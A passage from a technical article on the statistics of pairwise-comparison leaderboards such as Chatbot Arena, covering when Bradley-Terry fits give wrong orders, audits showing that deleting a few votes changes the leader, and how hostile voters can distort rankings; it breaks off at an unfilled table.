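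The proof also works for a finite set of votes, with observed win shares in place of $p_{ij}$, as long as the scores are finite. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that a squared penalty on the scores doesn't change the result. The penalty only adds a positive multiple of $\theta_i$ to the right side, which still increases with $\theta_i$. *fev-bench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for time-series forecasting, includes the same result for models tested on the same set of tasks. In that setting, a BT fit adds a scale and predicted win rates, but averaging win rates is enough to get the order.

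Tang and colleagues prove a more general version. The pairing doesn't have to be equal if $q_{ij} = q_i q_j$, which is roughly what happens when a platform draws the two opponents independently but draws some more often than others. The factor $q_i$ then cancels from item $i$'s equation, and the order follows an average win rate in which frequent opponents count for more. (Strictly, the average must include an item's imaginary meetings with itself, but these matter little when there are many items.)

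The result depends on the logistic curve. With Thurstone's Gaussian curve, the likelihood equations weight each pair by a factor that depends on the fitted gap, so the fit no longer reproduces the win totals and the proof fails.

Fang and colleagues note that the BT table has the highest total entropy of all tables with the same average win rates. The fit preserves each item's average and otherwise keeps the win probabilities as close to 50% as those averages allow.

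### An item that beats everyone can come second

Under strong stochastic transitivity, a stronger item does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent, so its average win rate is at least as high. With equal pairing and enough votes, the BT fit therefore gets the order right, even though its predicted win rates may be wrong. Under weak transitivity alone, the fit can get the order wrong. For example, suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. The average win rates are 0.51 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.25 for C, so the fit ranks B first, although A is favored against both.

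| Contest | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 99% | 81% |

A's two win rates add up to 1.02 in both columns, as the likelihood equations require. But the fit makes B a 2 to 1 favourite over A, when B actually loses to A slightly more often than it wins.

Whether this is an error depends on what the ranking is for. In voting theory, A is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a majority against each alternative, and B is the Borda winner. If someone uses the ranking to choose between A and B, it gives the wrong answer, and only because C is in the table. If the goal is to find the item most likely to beat a randomly chosen opponent, B is the better answer.

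There is also a statistical argument for B. A 51% win rate on a single pair needs about 10,000 votes to be two standard errors above 50%, while the gap of 0.23 between the average win rates of A and B reaches two standard errors with only about 24 votes per pair. A ranking chosen to match every majority will often follow noise, at least when many of the majorities are narrow. In the simulations described in the previous section, Tang and colleagues also found that the rating systems that predicted results better generally put fewer pairs in the wrong order.

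The strongest objection to average win rates is that they depend on who else takes part. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With equal pairing, all three tie. If someone enters an identical copy of C, then B's average rises to 53%, both copies of C stay at 50%, and A's falls to 47%. More votes don't undo this change. By contrast, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, show that when BT is true, the new competition from a copy changes any existing model's chance of ranking first by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of votes per pair. (The copy can still help its maker, who gets a second chance at a lucky score, but that advantage also disappears as votes accumulate.)

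Neither A's claim nor B's accounts for how much people care about a result. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users vote on whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else. Removing the information benefits them slightly, but low-income students may lose advice they need to work out how to afford college. The votes record which answer each person preferred but not by how much, so no ranking computed from them can find the option with the highest average benefit. Regression on numerical ratings could find it if people could rate accurately.

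A similar difference can arise when evaluators record both preferences and performance. *AnyRank* (2026) lists BT scores and mean performance for 15 robot-control programs on RoboArena, a platform for comparing them. PG-Fast has a mean of 0.432, higher than PG-FSQ's 0.418 and PG-Diff's 0.404, but the lowest BT score of the three. Each has more than 750 comparisons. Their BT scores differ by about 0.1 or less, with uncertainties of about 0.13 each, so this case could be chance. But the two orders could differ even without noise, because a preference vote records only which program did better, while a mean also depends on how much better it did.

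### Uneven pairing can reverse a strongly transitive order

Under strong transitivity there is no dispute about which item is best, and equal pairing finds it. Uneven pairing can still produce the wrong order. Take four items whose true order is A, B, C, D, with these win rates for the row against the column:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| B | 45% | – | 60% | 95% |
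| C | 40% | 40% | – | 60% |
| D | 5% | 5% | 40% | – |

If we count an item against itself as 50%, each row is at least as high as the row below it in every column, so strong transitivity holds. Now suppose voters compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. These pairs form a chain without loops, so BT scores can match all three win rates exactly:

$$\theta_A - \theta_C = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41, \qquad \theta_C - \theta_D = 0.41, \qquad \theta_B - \theta_D = \log\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94.$$

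Adding the first two gaps puts A 0.81 above D. B is 2.94 above D, so the fit ranks B above A by 2.13 log-odds. It predicts that B would win 89% of their contests, but B would actually win 45%.

The mistake comes from the missing contest between A and D. The BT scores imply that A would beat D only 69% of the time. The true figure is 95%, but there are no votes on that pair to correct the scores. More votes on the same three pairs would only make the wrong scores more precise. None of the tests in the previous section could detect the problem, because the chain has no loops.

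Rank Centrality makes the same mistake. In a chain, the flow between each compared pair balances, so the ratio of two neighbours' weights equals the odds between them. The weights of B, A, C and D are therefore in the proportions 19, 2.25, 1.5 and 1, and the random walk spends 80% of its time at B. So using a spectral method does not by itself correct for misspecification. With equal pairing, Rank Centrality does get strongly transitive orders right, because the walk is at least as likely to move from any opponent to the stronger of two items as to the weaker, and no more likely to leave the stronger one. The maximum-likelihood fit also gets these orders right.

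The order can be wrong even when every pair gets some votes. Suppose voters also compare A with B, A with D, and B with C, but less often than the original three pairs. The maximum-likelihood fit still ranks B above A until each added pair has about 0.64 times as many votes as each original pair. Half as many wouldn't be enough, even with unlimited votes overall. Weighting all pairs equally would fix this case, but it can't fix the chain, where three pairs have no votes.

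Tang and colleagues construct a similar counterexample with five players, numbered from best to worst, and test whether confidence intervals would reveal the problem. The win rates are strongly transitive. The only contests are 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 3 against 5, all equally frequent. Player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. But player 3 faces only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time. With unlimited data, the fitted scores for players 1 to 5 are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0, which puts player 3 far above player 2.

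They then simulated 10,000 games and resampled them 100 times, following the procedure Chatbot Arena used for its confidence intervals. The interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile was 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. Anyone reading these intervals would be confident in the wrong order. Resampling shows how much the scores would vary with a new set of votes on the same pairs, but it does not show how they would change with different pairs.

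The contrast with a correctly specified model is sharp. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, study very uneven pairings when BT is true. They treat every comparison as an electrical resistor of one unit joining two items, and let $R_{ij}$ be the effective resistance between $i$ and $j$. Under suitable conditions, including a bounded range of scores, the error in the fitted gap $\theta_i - \theta_j$ is with high probability at most a constant times

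$$\sqrt{R_{ij} \log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is a spectral gap that measures how well connected the whole comparison graph is. With $m$ votes on each link of the four-item chain, the resistance between A and B is $3/m$, because there are three links in a row. If BT were true, the gap between A and B would be harder to estimate than the gap between A and C, but more votes would eventually settle both. In the misspecified example, more votes only bring the estimated gap closer to the wrong value of 2.13.

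Pairing on real platforms is far from random. If opponents were drawn independently, the scores of the two players in a game would be uncorrelated. Tang and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 in chess, 0.46 in StarCraft, 0.57 in Scrabble and 0.37 on Chatbot Arena. Strong players mostly meet strong players, and most chess games were between players within 20 percentile points of each other. On Chatbot Arena, part of the correlation probably arises because models are retired, since models available at the same time tend to be of similar quality.

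Some uneven pairings help, so some of these rankings may still be right. In the earlier example, where A beats everyone 51% of the time but comes second, suppose voters compare only A with B and B with C. The fit then matches both win rates exactly and gives the order A, B, C. The same is true of any weakly transitive table if voters compare only neighbours in the true order. Matching players of similar strength partly approximates this. But nobody knows the true order in advance, and errors in early rankings affect later pairings.

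### Which methods converge without BT

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, work out how much structure different methods need. The votes arrive independently, each on a randomly drawn pair. When the win probabilities are weakly transitive, an optimal order is one that puts $i$ above $j$ whenever $i$ beats $j$ more than half the time. The paper proves convergence to an optimal order under three conditions, each more general than the one above it:

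| Condition on the win probabilities | Methods that converge |
|---|---|
| BT is true | Rank Centrality and HodgeRank |
| Low noise | Borda counts from a matrix of win rates, and the BT maximum-likelihood fit |
| Generalised low noise | A new method based on support vector machines |

HodgeRank is the least-squares fit from the previous section. The low-noise condition requires that if $i$ beats $j$ more than half the time, $i$ also has the higher average win rate. Strong transitivity implies this, apart from ties. When every pair is compared equally often, the BT fit ranks items by average win rate, so the condition is almost exactly what is needed for the ranking to agree with every pairwise majority. The example with A at 51% violates the condition because A beats B but has a lower average win rate.

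These results hold when each pair counts equally, so they don't contradict the four-item example. A matrix of win rates has one entry per pair, however many votes that pair received. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit gives more influence to pairs with more votes, and in the four-item example it can converge to the wrong order even when every pair has some votes and the low-noise condition holds. The guarantee for maximum likelihood therefore applies to a fit on the win rates, not to one on unevenly distributed raw votes.

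The generalised condition replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It holds if some set of weights on the opponents makes the weighted averages agree with every majority. In the 51% example, giving A and B equal weight and C none produces averages of 0.505 for A, 0.495 for B and 0.25 for C, which is the right order. The new method learns such weights from the observed majorities, so it can rank A first where both Borda and BT fail, but only after enough votes to establish that A beats B.

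### Ranking by win counts

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from a different definition of the correct order. They define the strength of item $i$ as its average win rate,

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n p_{ij},$$

with $p_{ii} = 1/2$, and place no conditions at all on the win probabilities. Even cycles are allowed. Their method simply ranks items by the number of votes they have won.

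The sampling has to be random for this to work. Every pair has $r$ opportunities for a vote, and each opportunity produces one with probability $p$, independently of everything else. Each item then takes part in about $npr$ votes. If the gap in $\tau$ between the $k$th item and the next is at least

$$8\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npr}},$$

the $k$ items with the most wins are the true top $k$ with probability at least $1 - n^{-14}$. If every gap between neighbours is that large, the entire order is right with probability at least $1 - n^{-13}$. No method can do much better. When the gap is only 1/7 of $\sqrt{\log n/(npr)}$ and $p$ isn't too small, any method fails at least one time in seven on some table of win probabilities, and this remains true even if one allows only BT tables.

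The difference between the constants 8 and 1/7 is large in practice. The Chatbot Arena data in the previous section had 129 models with about 23,157 votes each. If the pairing had been random, the guarantee would cover gaps of at least about 12 percentage points in average win rate. Shah and Wainwright note that replacing 8 with 4 still keeps the chance of error below $n^{-2}$, which lowers the threshold to about 6 points. The impossibility result applies only to gaps of about 0.2 points or less. A 7-point difference on the Elo scale corresponds to at most about 1 percentage point of average win rate, so for the closest ranks, the theory doesn't guarantee the correct order or show that it can't be found.

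A complete ranking needs many more votes. Suppose the stronger item in every pair wins with probability $1/2 + \gamma$. Adjacent items in the ranking then differ by only $2\gamma/n$ in average win rate, and win counting needs on the order of $n^3 \log n/\gamma^2$ votes. For 100 items and a 60% win rate, that is about 460 million, ignoring constants. According to Shah and Wainwright, the earlier analysis by Rajkumar and Agarwal requires at least $\log n/(\gamma^2\mu^2)$ votes, where $\mu$ can be as small as $1/n^2$. With $\mu$ that small, the 100-item example would need a hundred times as many votes.

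Shah and Wainwright ran simulations to compare two ways of finding the top 125 of 500 items: win counting and Spectral MLE, which refines a spectral estimate using the BT likelihood. Both methods succeeded when the votes came from a BT or Thurstone model. Spectral MLE often or always failed in three other cases: a BT table with one item that broke transitivity, a strongly transitive table that violated BT, and a mixture of two groups of voters with opposite preferences. Win counting always found the right items in these cases, and it took about one hundred-thousandth of the computing time.

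These failures are weaker evidence against BT than they seem. Every pair in the simulations had the same number of votes, so by the proof above, an exact maximum-likelihood fit would have given the same order as win counting. The failures must come from the spectral starting point or the way Spectral MLE refines it, not from the BT likelihood. They do show that two methods that perform equally well under BT can behave very differently when the model is false.

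Win counting also did better than Spectral MLE on three Amazon Mechanical Turk datasets where the correct order was known. Workers compared distances between cities (17% of answers were wrong), the pitch of piano keys (20%), and the number of spelling mistakes in texts (40%). The datasets are small, with 8 to 16 items and 184 to 408 comparisons each, but the pairs were chosen at random, as the theory requires.

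Random sampling means something stronger here than in the first section's guarantee for Rank Centrality, where increasing the number of votes per pair, $k$, never adds new opponents. Suppose an item meets 60 random opponents and its win probabilities against the whole field have a standard deviation of 0.2. Its average win probability against those 60 will differ from its average against the whole field by about 0.026 (one standard deviation), however many votes each pair receives. Under Shah and Wainwright's sampling, increasing $r$ adds new opponents until every pair has met, so the error from which opponents an item happens to meet also disappears.

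Shah and Wainwright leave open the case where voters can compare only certain pairs. Win counting doesn't use indirect comparisons, so it can't adjust for the strength of an item's opponents. In the four-item chain, with equal votes on the three pairs, C has the most wins because it is in twice as many votes as A or B. Dividing each item's wins by its number of votes removes that advantage but still puts B above A, because B's only opponent is D.

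## Finding how few votes decide the ranking

The last section described errors in the order that more votes couldn't correct, because they came from the model or the choice of pairs. Real platforms also have a finite number of votes, and the order sometimes depends on very few of them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ask how few votes must be deleted to change which model ranks first. In a public set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two is enough.

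Trying every possible deletion isn't practical, because that dataset contains about 1.65 billion pairs of votes and each pair would need a new fit. The audit therefore uses a quick estimate to pick out votes whose deletion might change the ranking, and refits the model only to check them.

### The audit as a procedure

1. Fit the BT model to all the votes and note which items are in the top $k$.
2. List every pair with one item inside the top $k$ and one outside, and sort the pairs by score gap. The top $k$ can change only if one of these pairs changes order, so no other pairs matter.
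3. Take the pair with the smallest gap. For every vote in the dataset, including votes between other items, estimate how much the gap would shrink if that vote were missing.
4. Drop the votes with the largest estimates, up to a chosen share of the data, such as 1%.
5. Refit the model to the remaining votes. If the two items have changed places, stop and report the dropped votes. Otherwise, go on to the next pair.

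To look for the smallest number of votes that changes the order, one can drop one vote, then two, and so on until it changes. With 64 models and $k = 1$, there are 63 pairs to check. Chatbot Arena allows ties, and the fit counts a tie as one win for each side and an ordinary win as two wins for the winner.

The estimate in step 3 comes from the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, a method that Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager introduced in 2020 for statistical analyses in general.

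### How hard each vote pulls

Give each vote $n$ a multiplier $\omega_n$, which is 1 if the vote counts and 0 if we drop it. The influence of the vote is the rate at which the fitted scores change with its multiplier. The standard formula, which appears in Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, is

$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial \omega_n} = (y_n - p_n)\, H^{-1} x_n, \qquad H = \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\, x_n x_n^\top.$$

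Here $x_n$ has a 1 for the first item in the vote, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. The result $y_n$ is 1 if the first item won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ is the fitted probability that the first item wins. One score must be fixed at zero so that $H$ has an inverse. Dropping the vote changes the scores by roughly minus this amount.

The factor $y_n - p_n$ measures how surprising the result was. If a model loses to an equal, the factor's size is 0.5. If it loses to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time, the size is 0.95, so the second loss pulls the model's score down almost twice as hard.

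The other factor depends on where the vote sits in the comparison graph. Treat the votes as electrical links, as in the previous section, but let each one conduct $p_n(1-p_n)$ units, and pass one unit of current from the leader to the runner-up. The effect of a vote on the gap between them is its surprise times the voltage between the two items it compares. If the leader and runner-up have similar numbers of votes and many opponents, every other item sits near the middle voltage, which gives these approximate effects:

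| Dropped vote | Surprise | Share of full voltage | Relative effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up lost to the leader | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Runner-up lost to another equal | 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Runner-up lost to a much weaker model | 0.95 | 1/2 | 0.48 |
| Vote between two other models | any | about 0 | about 0 |

The last row explains why, in all of Huang and colleagues' Chatbot Arena experiments, every vote the audit dropped involved at least one of the two models that changed places.

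A single vote moves a score very little. For a model with 3,000 votes and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.2, dropping one very surprising loss raises the score by about $0.95/600 = 0.0016$, or 0.3 points on the Elo scale. With half as many votes, the effect would be twice as large, so the pair with the smallest gap isn't always the easiest to reverse. To change the top three on Chatbot Arena, the audit dropped 29 losses by the sixth-placed model, which then overtook the third.

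The formula in Huang and colleagues has an extra factor of $p_n(1-p_n)$, so anyone implementing the audit should be careful with it. As written, it would give a loss to a much weaker opponent less influence than a loss to an equal. The votes the audit selected include losses to much weaker models, so the code probably used the standard formula.

The estimate also assumes that $H$ stays the same when a vote is removed. A one-step Newton correction accounts for the change in $H$ by dividing the estimate by $1 - h_n$, where $h_n = p_n(1-p_n)\,x_n^\top H^{-1} x_n$. For a vote between two models with $m$ votes each, $h_n$ is roughly $2/m$. The correction is negligible with thousands of votes per model but is about 10% with 20.

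### Why a flip is certain and a pass is not

The audit uses an approximation only to choose which votes to remove. It then refits the model without them, so a flip it reports doesn't depend on the approximation, and anyone can repeat the fit to check it. In all nine datasets that Huang and colleagues tested, the refit confirmed that the leader had changed.

A small decisive set of votes may exist even if the audit finds none. The method estimates each vote's effect separately and adds the estimates up, so it can miss votes that matter only in combination, a problem statisticians call masking. For example, if two votes support the same odd result, dropping one may barely move the score because the other remains, while dropping both moves it a lot. Removing votes one at a time and recomputing the influences after each removal can reduce the problem, but Huang and colleagues did not do this,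 and even that would not guarantee finding the smallest set.

For the same reason, the number of votes the audit reports is an upper bound on the true minimum. A better search could find a smaller set, but the verified set would still change the ranking.

### Two votes on Chatbot Arena, 92 on MT-bench

Huang and colleagues ran the audit on two sports and several leaderboards, including MT-bench. MT-bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions designed to separate models by abilities such as reasoning and mathematics. Its human votes come from 58 expert judges, mostly graduate students, and compare only six models. Two of the leaderboards also have votes cast by a language model acting as judge.

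| Dataset | Votes or games | Dropped to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
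| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Lower positions on Chatbot Arena can be just as sensitive. Changing the top five took deleting three votes, and changing the top ten or the top twenty took deleting one. The top three were harder to change and required deleting 29.

The two decisive votes are both losses by GPT-4-0125-preview, which was second to GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which of them led, but dropping a model's losses can only raise its score, so the model that lost these votes must have been second.) In one vote, a user asked how to write Python classes that other people could install with pip. GPT-4 gave a full guide with code, from the folder layout to publishing the package, but the user preferred Vicuna-13B's short outline, which broke off mid-sentence. In the other, a computer science student wanted ideas for challenging C++ projects to put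 on a CV. GPT-4 suggested projects such as a memory allocator and a compiler, but lost to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, 45th on the leaderboard, which mostly suggested AI applications with no particular connection to C++.

Huang and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.1, compare both pairs of answers, and each time it picked GPT-4's answer as the one a typical user would prefer. They suggest treating such votes as outliers. But the audit is designed to find surprising votes, so the votes it finds will usually look odd. A model that should win 95% of its votes against some opponent should also lose one in 20, even when every voter is careful. Deleting only those losses would bias the ranking in the model's favour. The content of these two conversations also has no effect on the fit, which uses only which models met and which one won. Any other loss by the same model to Vicuna-13B would have had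 exactly the same influence.

### Flipping votes, adding votes and removing a model

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extend the audit to cover dropping votes, reversing their results, and adding new votes. They allow changes to at most 5% of each dataset. The table compares their results with the earlier drop counts.

| Dataset | Dropped (Huang and colleagues) | Dropped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flipped | Added, with chosen results |
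|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |

Flipping votes changes the ranking with the fewest changes to the data. In the influence formula, dropping a win that had probability $p$ removes a pull of $1-p$, and adding a loss in its place contributes a further pull of $p$, so the total is always 1, whoever the opponent was. Flipping a vote between equals therefore has twice the effect of dropping it, while flipping a very surprising vote has only slightly more. For MT-bench, Vision Arena and tennis, the number of flips needed is exactly half the number of drops in the same paper.

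Each paper's drop count is an upper bound, so the two don't contradict each other. If both papers fit the same votes in the same way, as they appear to for Chatbot Arena, the smaller count is the better bound. It also improves the bound for flips. Dropping two of the runner-up's losses puts it first, and turning those losses into wins would put it further ahead, so two flips must be enough, although the search found three. For WebDev Arena, the gap between 18 and 179 shows how far from the minimum a search can end up.

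The "none found" entries for added votes don't show that the rankings are safe from them. On MT-bench, adding a vote for the weakest model over the leader would have nearly the same effect as flipping one, so about 50 or 60 copies of that vote should be enough to change the ranking, well within the 5% limit of about 168. The search probably missed this because it tried each combination of pairing and result only once, and six models have only 30 such combinations.

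The order as a whole is much more stable than first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose 30 flips on Chatbot Arena to change the entire ranking as much as possible, and Kendall's tau between the old and new orders was still about 0.985. With 64 models, about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. Thirty well-chosen deletions lowered tau only to about 0.994, and random changes had almost no effect. The order is less stable in small datasets. On the 278 tennis matches, 30 flips lowered tau to nearly zero, though that is more than a tenth of all the results.

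Removing a whole model, as happens when a platform retires one, changes the ranking more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes it took part in, 28 other models changed rank. One moved ten places, and five members of the top ten changed. Tau fell by only 0.03, so most of these moves were probably between close neighbours. In basketball, removing one team moved 27 others, one by 13 places. On MT-bench, removing a model and 30% of the votes changed no other model's rank.

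If BT held exactly, removing a model would leave the true order of the others unchanged and change only the noise in their scores. But that noise could explain many of the 28 moves, since losing 6.2% of the votes at random would shift a typical gap by about a quarter of its standard error. The rest could come from misspecification, because when BT is wrong, the fitted order depends on which other models are included. The number of votes involving a model was the best predictor of how much its removal mattered, but the correlation was only 0.41.

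### Fragile methods or near-ties

One can read the two-vote result as evidence that BT rankings are unreliable, or as evidence that two models were practically tied. A rough calculation favours the second reading. Suppose the leader and runner-up each have $m$ votes, with an average $p(1-p)$ of $v$. The gap between their scores has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/(mv)}$, and one well-chosen deletion moves it by about $1/(mv)$. Overturning a lead of $z$ standard errors therefore takes about

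$$z\sqrt{2mv}$$

deletions, or somewhat more, because the most surprising votes run out.

We can use this to convert the drop counts into leads measured in standard errors. With $v = 0.2$ and the average number of votes per item, the leads are about 0.07 standard errors on Chatbot Arena, 0.4 in basketball, 1.3 in tennis and 4 on MT-bench (human votes), so only the MT-bench lead is clear.

Random deletions support the Chatbot Arena figure. In each of 100 trials, Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, and the leader stayed the same in 77 trials. Deleting 1% at random typically moves a gap by a tenth of its standard error. For that to reverse the order 23% of the time, the gap must be about 0.07 standard errors, which matches the estimate from the two decisive votes. In every other dataset, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials.

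With a lead that small, the votes are almost no evidence of which GPT-4 version people preferred. If the true gap was as large as the estimated one, the lead would have needed about 800 times as many votes to reach two standard errors. A different ranking method might have put the other version first, but it couldn't have shown which one people preferred from these votes either. The BT fit also isn't especially sensitive to outliers, because the surprise of a vote can never exceed 1.

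Huang and colleagues also link fragile rankings to narrow margins. When they removed all votes involving the runner-up, the number of deletions needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. Removing the second- to fifth-ranked models raised it to 63. The voters and kinds of prompts were the same, so the size of the lead must account for most of the difference.

This also weakens their suggestion that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. Its AI-judged version, which uses no human experts, also needed 40 deletions, or 1.67%. The percentages for MT-bench and Chatbot Arena aren't comparable either. Each of the six models on MT-bench takes part in a third of the votes, while a typical model among the 64 on Chatbot Arena takes part in 3%, so overturning the same lead in log-odds would take about ten times as large a share of the votes on MT-bench.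 Better questions may well separate models more clearly, but these percentages aren't evidence of that.

For the same reason, a fixed threshold such as 1% of the votes is a poor test of whether a ranking is trustworthy. The tennis ranking passes that test even though its leader is only about 1.3 standard errors ahead. But a leader with 3,000 votes on a platform the size of the Chatbot Arena dataset could be two standard errors ahead and still lose first place after about 70 votes, or 0.12% of the data, are deleted.

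Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. More votes make a given lead more significant, but they don't increase the share needed to erase it. Deleting the right 0.8% or so of one model's votes erases a 7-point lead on the Elo scale, whether that model has a thousand votes or a million. This matters if a small fraction of the votes could be wrong in the same direction, for instance because they came from one group of users or one faulty data source. Random, independent errors are not a concern here because the standard error already accounts for them.

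### Requiring a statistically clear change

Both papers also tested rankings that take confidence intervals into account. Huang and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's former rule, under which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Several models can share first place under this rule, and Huang and colleagues counted any change in this group as a change at the top.

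On Chatbot Arena, it took 29 deletions to bring another model into the leading group, compared with two to change the leader. On Search Arena, it took only 25, compared with 61 to change the leader. Intervals don't eliminate borderline cases, because a model can also narrowly make or miss the leading group.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the lower model's whole 95% interval must end up above the higher model's. For each dataset, they chose the pair of neighbours, anywhere in the ranking, that came closest to meeting it. On Chatbot Arena, these were the models in 22nd and 23rd place. Reversing their order took two deletions or one flip, and separating their intervals in the new order took 19 deletions or 12 flips. Across the datasets, the strict condition needed about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing the order alone, and in several cases the search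 failed to meet it within its 5% limit.

Nineteen is still a small number for turning a near-tie into an apparently clear result. By the calculation above, one of the two models probably had only a few hundred votes. The count may also be too low, because the paper's data format enters each vote twice, once from each model's side. If the interval formula counts both entries, the intervals are about 30% too narrow.

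### How Arena now reports ties

According to the blog of LMArena (2026), the platform's current way of showing ranks dates from November 2025. Every model now has its own rank, based only on its score, and a "rank spread" next to it. Arena defines the two ends of the spread as follows:

- The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

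A copy of the text leaderboard from November 2026 shows how this works. The top five models on Arena were:

| Rank | Developer | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Anthropic | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |

The leader's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. Only the second and third models have upper limits above 1516, so the leader could be as low as third. This spread shows that the leaderboard doesn't establish which model is best, but someone who reads only the rank column now sees a single winner. The old system would have shown a three-way tie.

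Arena adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule counts too many models as tied. The leader's spread, 1–3, overlaps the fourth model's, 3–10, because both include third place. Yet the fourth model's score interval ends at 1513, below the leader's lower limit of 1516. Comparing the score intervals directly is a better guide, though still conservative, because the difference between two equally precise scores must be about 2.8 times its standard error before their 95% intervals separate.

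Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 22 November, but the leader had taken part in only 4,273 of them. Its 4-point lead over second place is about 0.7 standard errors, and deleting roughly 55 of its wins would probably erase that lead. In the software category on the same day, Arena (2026) put the leader one point ahead, at 1549 to 1548, after more than three million votes.

LMArena itself has used the near-tie argument. *The Leaderboard Illusion* claims that submitting the same model twice could produce substantially different scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the differences were within a reasonable confidence interval. If so, a difference of that size between two distinct models is also weak evidence that one is better.

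Since the votes that both papers analysed were collected, LMArena has switched to computing its intervals from a formula instead of resampling the votes, mainly for speed. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began to exclude users with statistically anomalous voting patterns in September 2025. It also began to mark a score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before its release and doesn't yet have enough new votes. In January 2026, the site began applying its filters more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly, although scores based on few votes could move more. Ordinary data cleaning seems to affect the rankings more like random deletion than like the audit's worst case.

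In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons between two models. The extra votes narrowed the confidence intervals but introduced two biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the BT fit for each bias. As with the uneven pairings in the previous section, confidence intervals would not have revealed either problem.

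## Estimating what a hostile minority can do

The audit in the previous section searched a finished dataset for damaging votes. Hostile voters can't delete or change anyone else's votes. They can only add their own, usually on pairs that the platform picks, but they may be able to add a lot of them. The damage depends on their share of the votes and on how they vote. Papers on the subject make one of three assumptions about how they vote, listed here from weakest to strongest:

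- Careless voters choose an answer at random.
- Flipping voters form an honest preference and then report the opposite. Datar and colleagues note that Suh, Tan and Zhao assumed this in 2017.
- Byzantine voters, as the first section explained, can coordinate and vote in any way, with full knowledge of the data and the algorithm.

### Bad votes on a single pair

Suppose the stronger item in a pair wins a share $p$ of the honest votes, and a fraction $f$ of all votes on the pair come from bad voters. With enough votes for chance not to matter, the stronger item's observed win rate is

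$$\begin{aligned}
\text{careless voters:} \quad & (1-f)\,p + \tfrac{f}{2} \\
\text{flipping voters:} \quad & (1-f)\,p + f(1-p) \\
\text{voters who always choose the weaker item:} \quad & (1-f)\,p
\end{aligned}$$

Careless voters shrink the margin over 50% by a factor of $1-f$, so they never reverse the order as long as some voters are honest. Flipping voters shrink it by $1-2f$, so the order holds until they cast half the votes. Voters who always choose the weaker item are the worst case for a single pair. They reverse the order once

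$$f > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

The table shows the observed win rate when 20% of votes are bad, and the fraction of voters who must always choose the weaker item to reverse the pair's ranking.

| Honest win rate | 20% careless | 20% flipping | 20% always weaker | Always-weaker fraction that reverses the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
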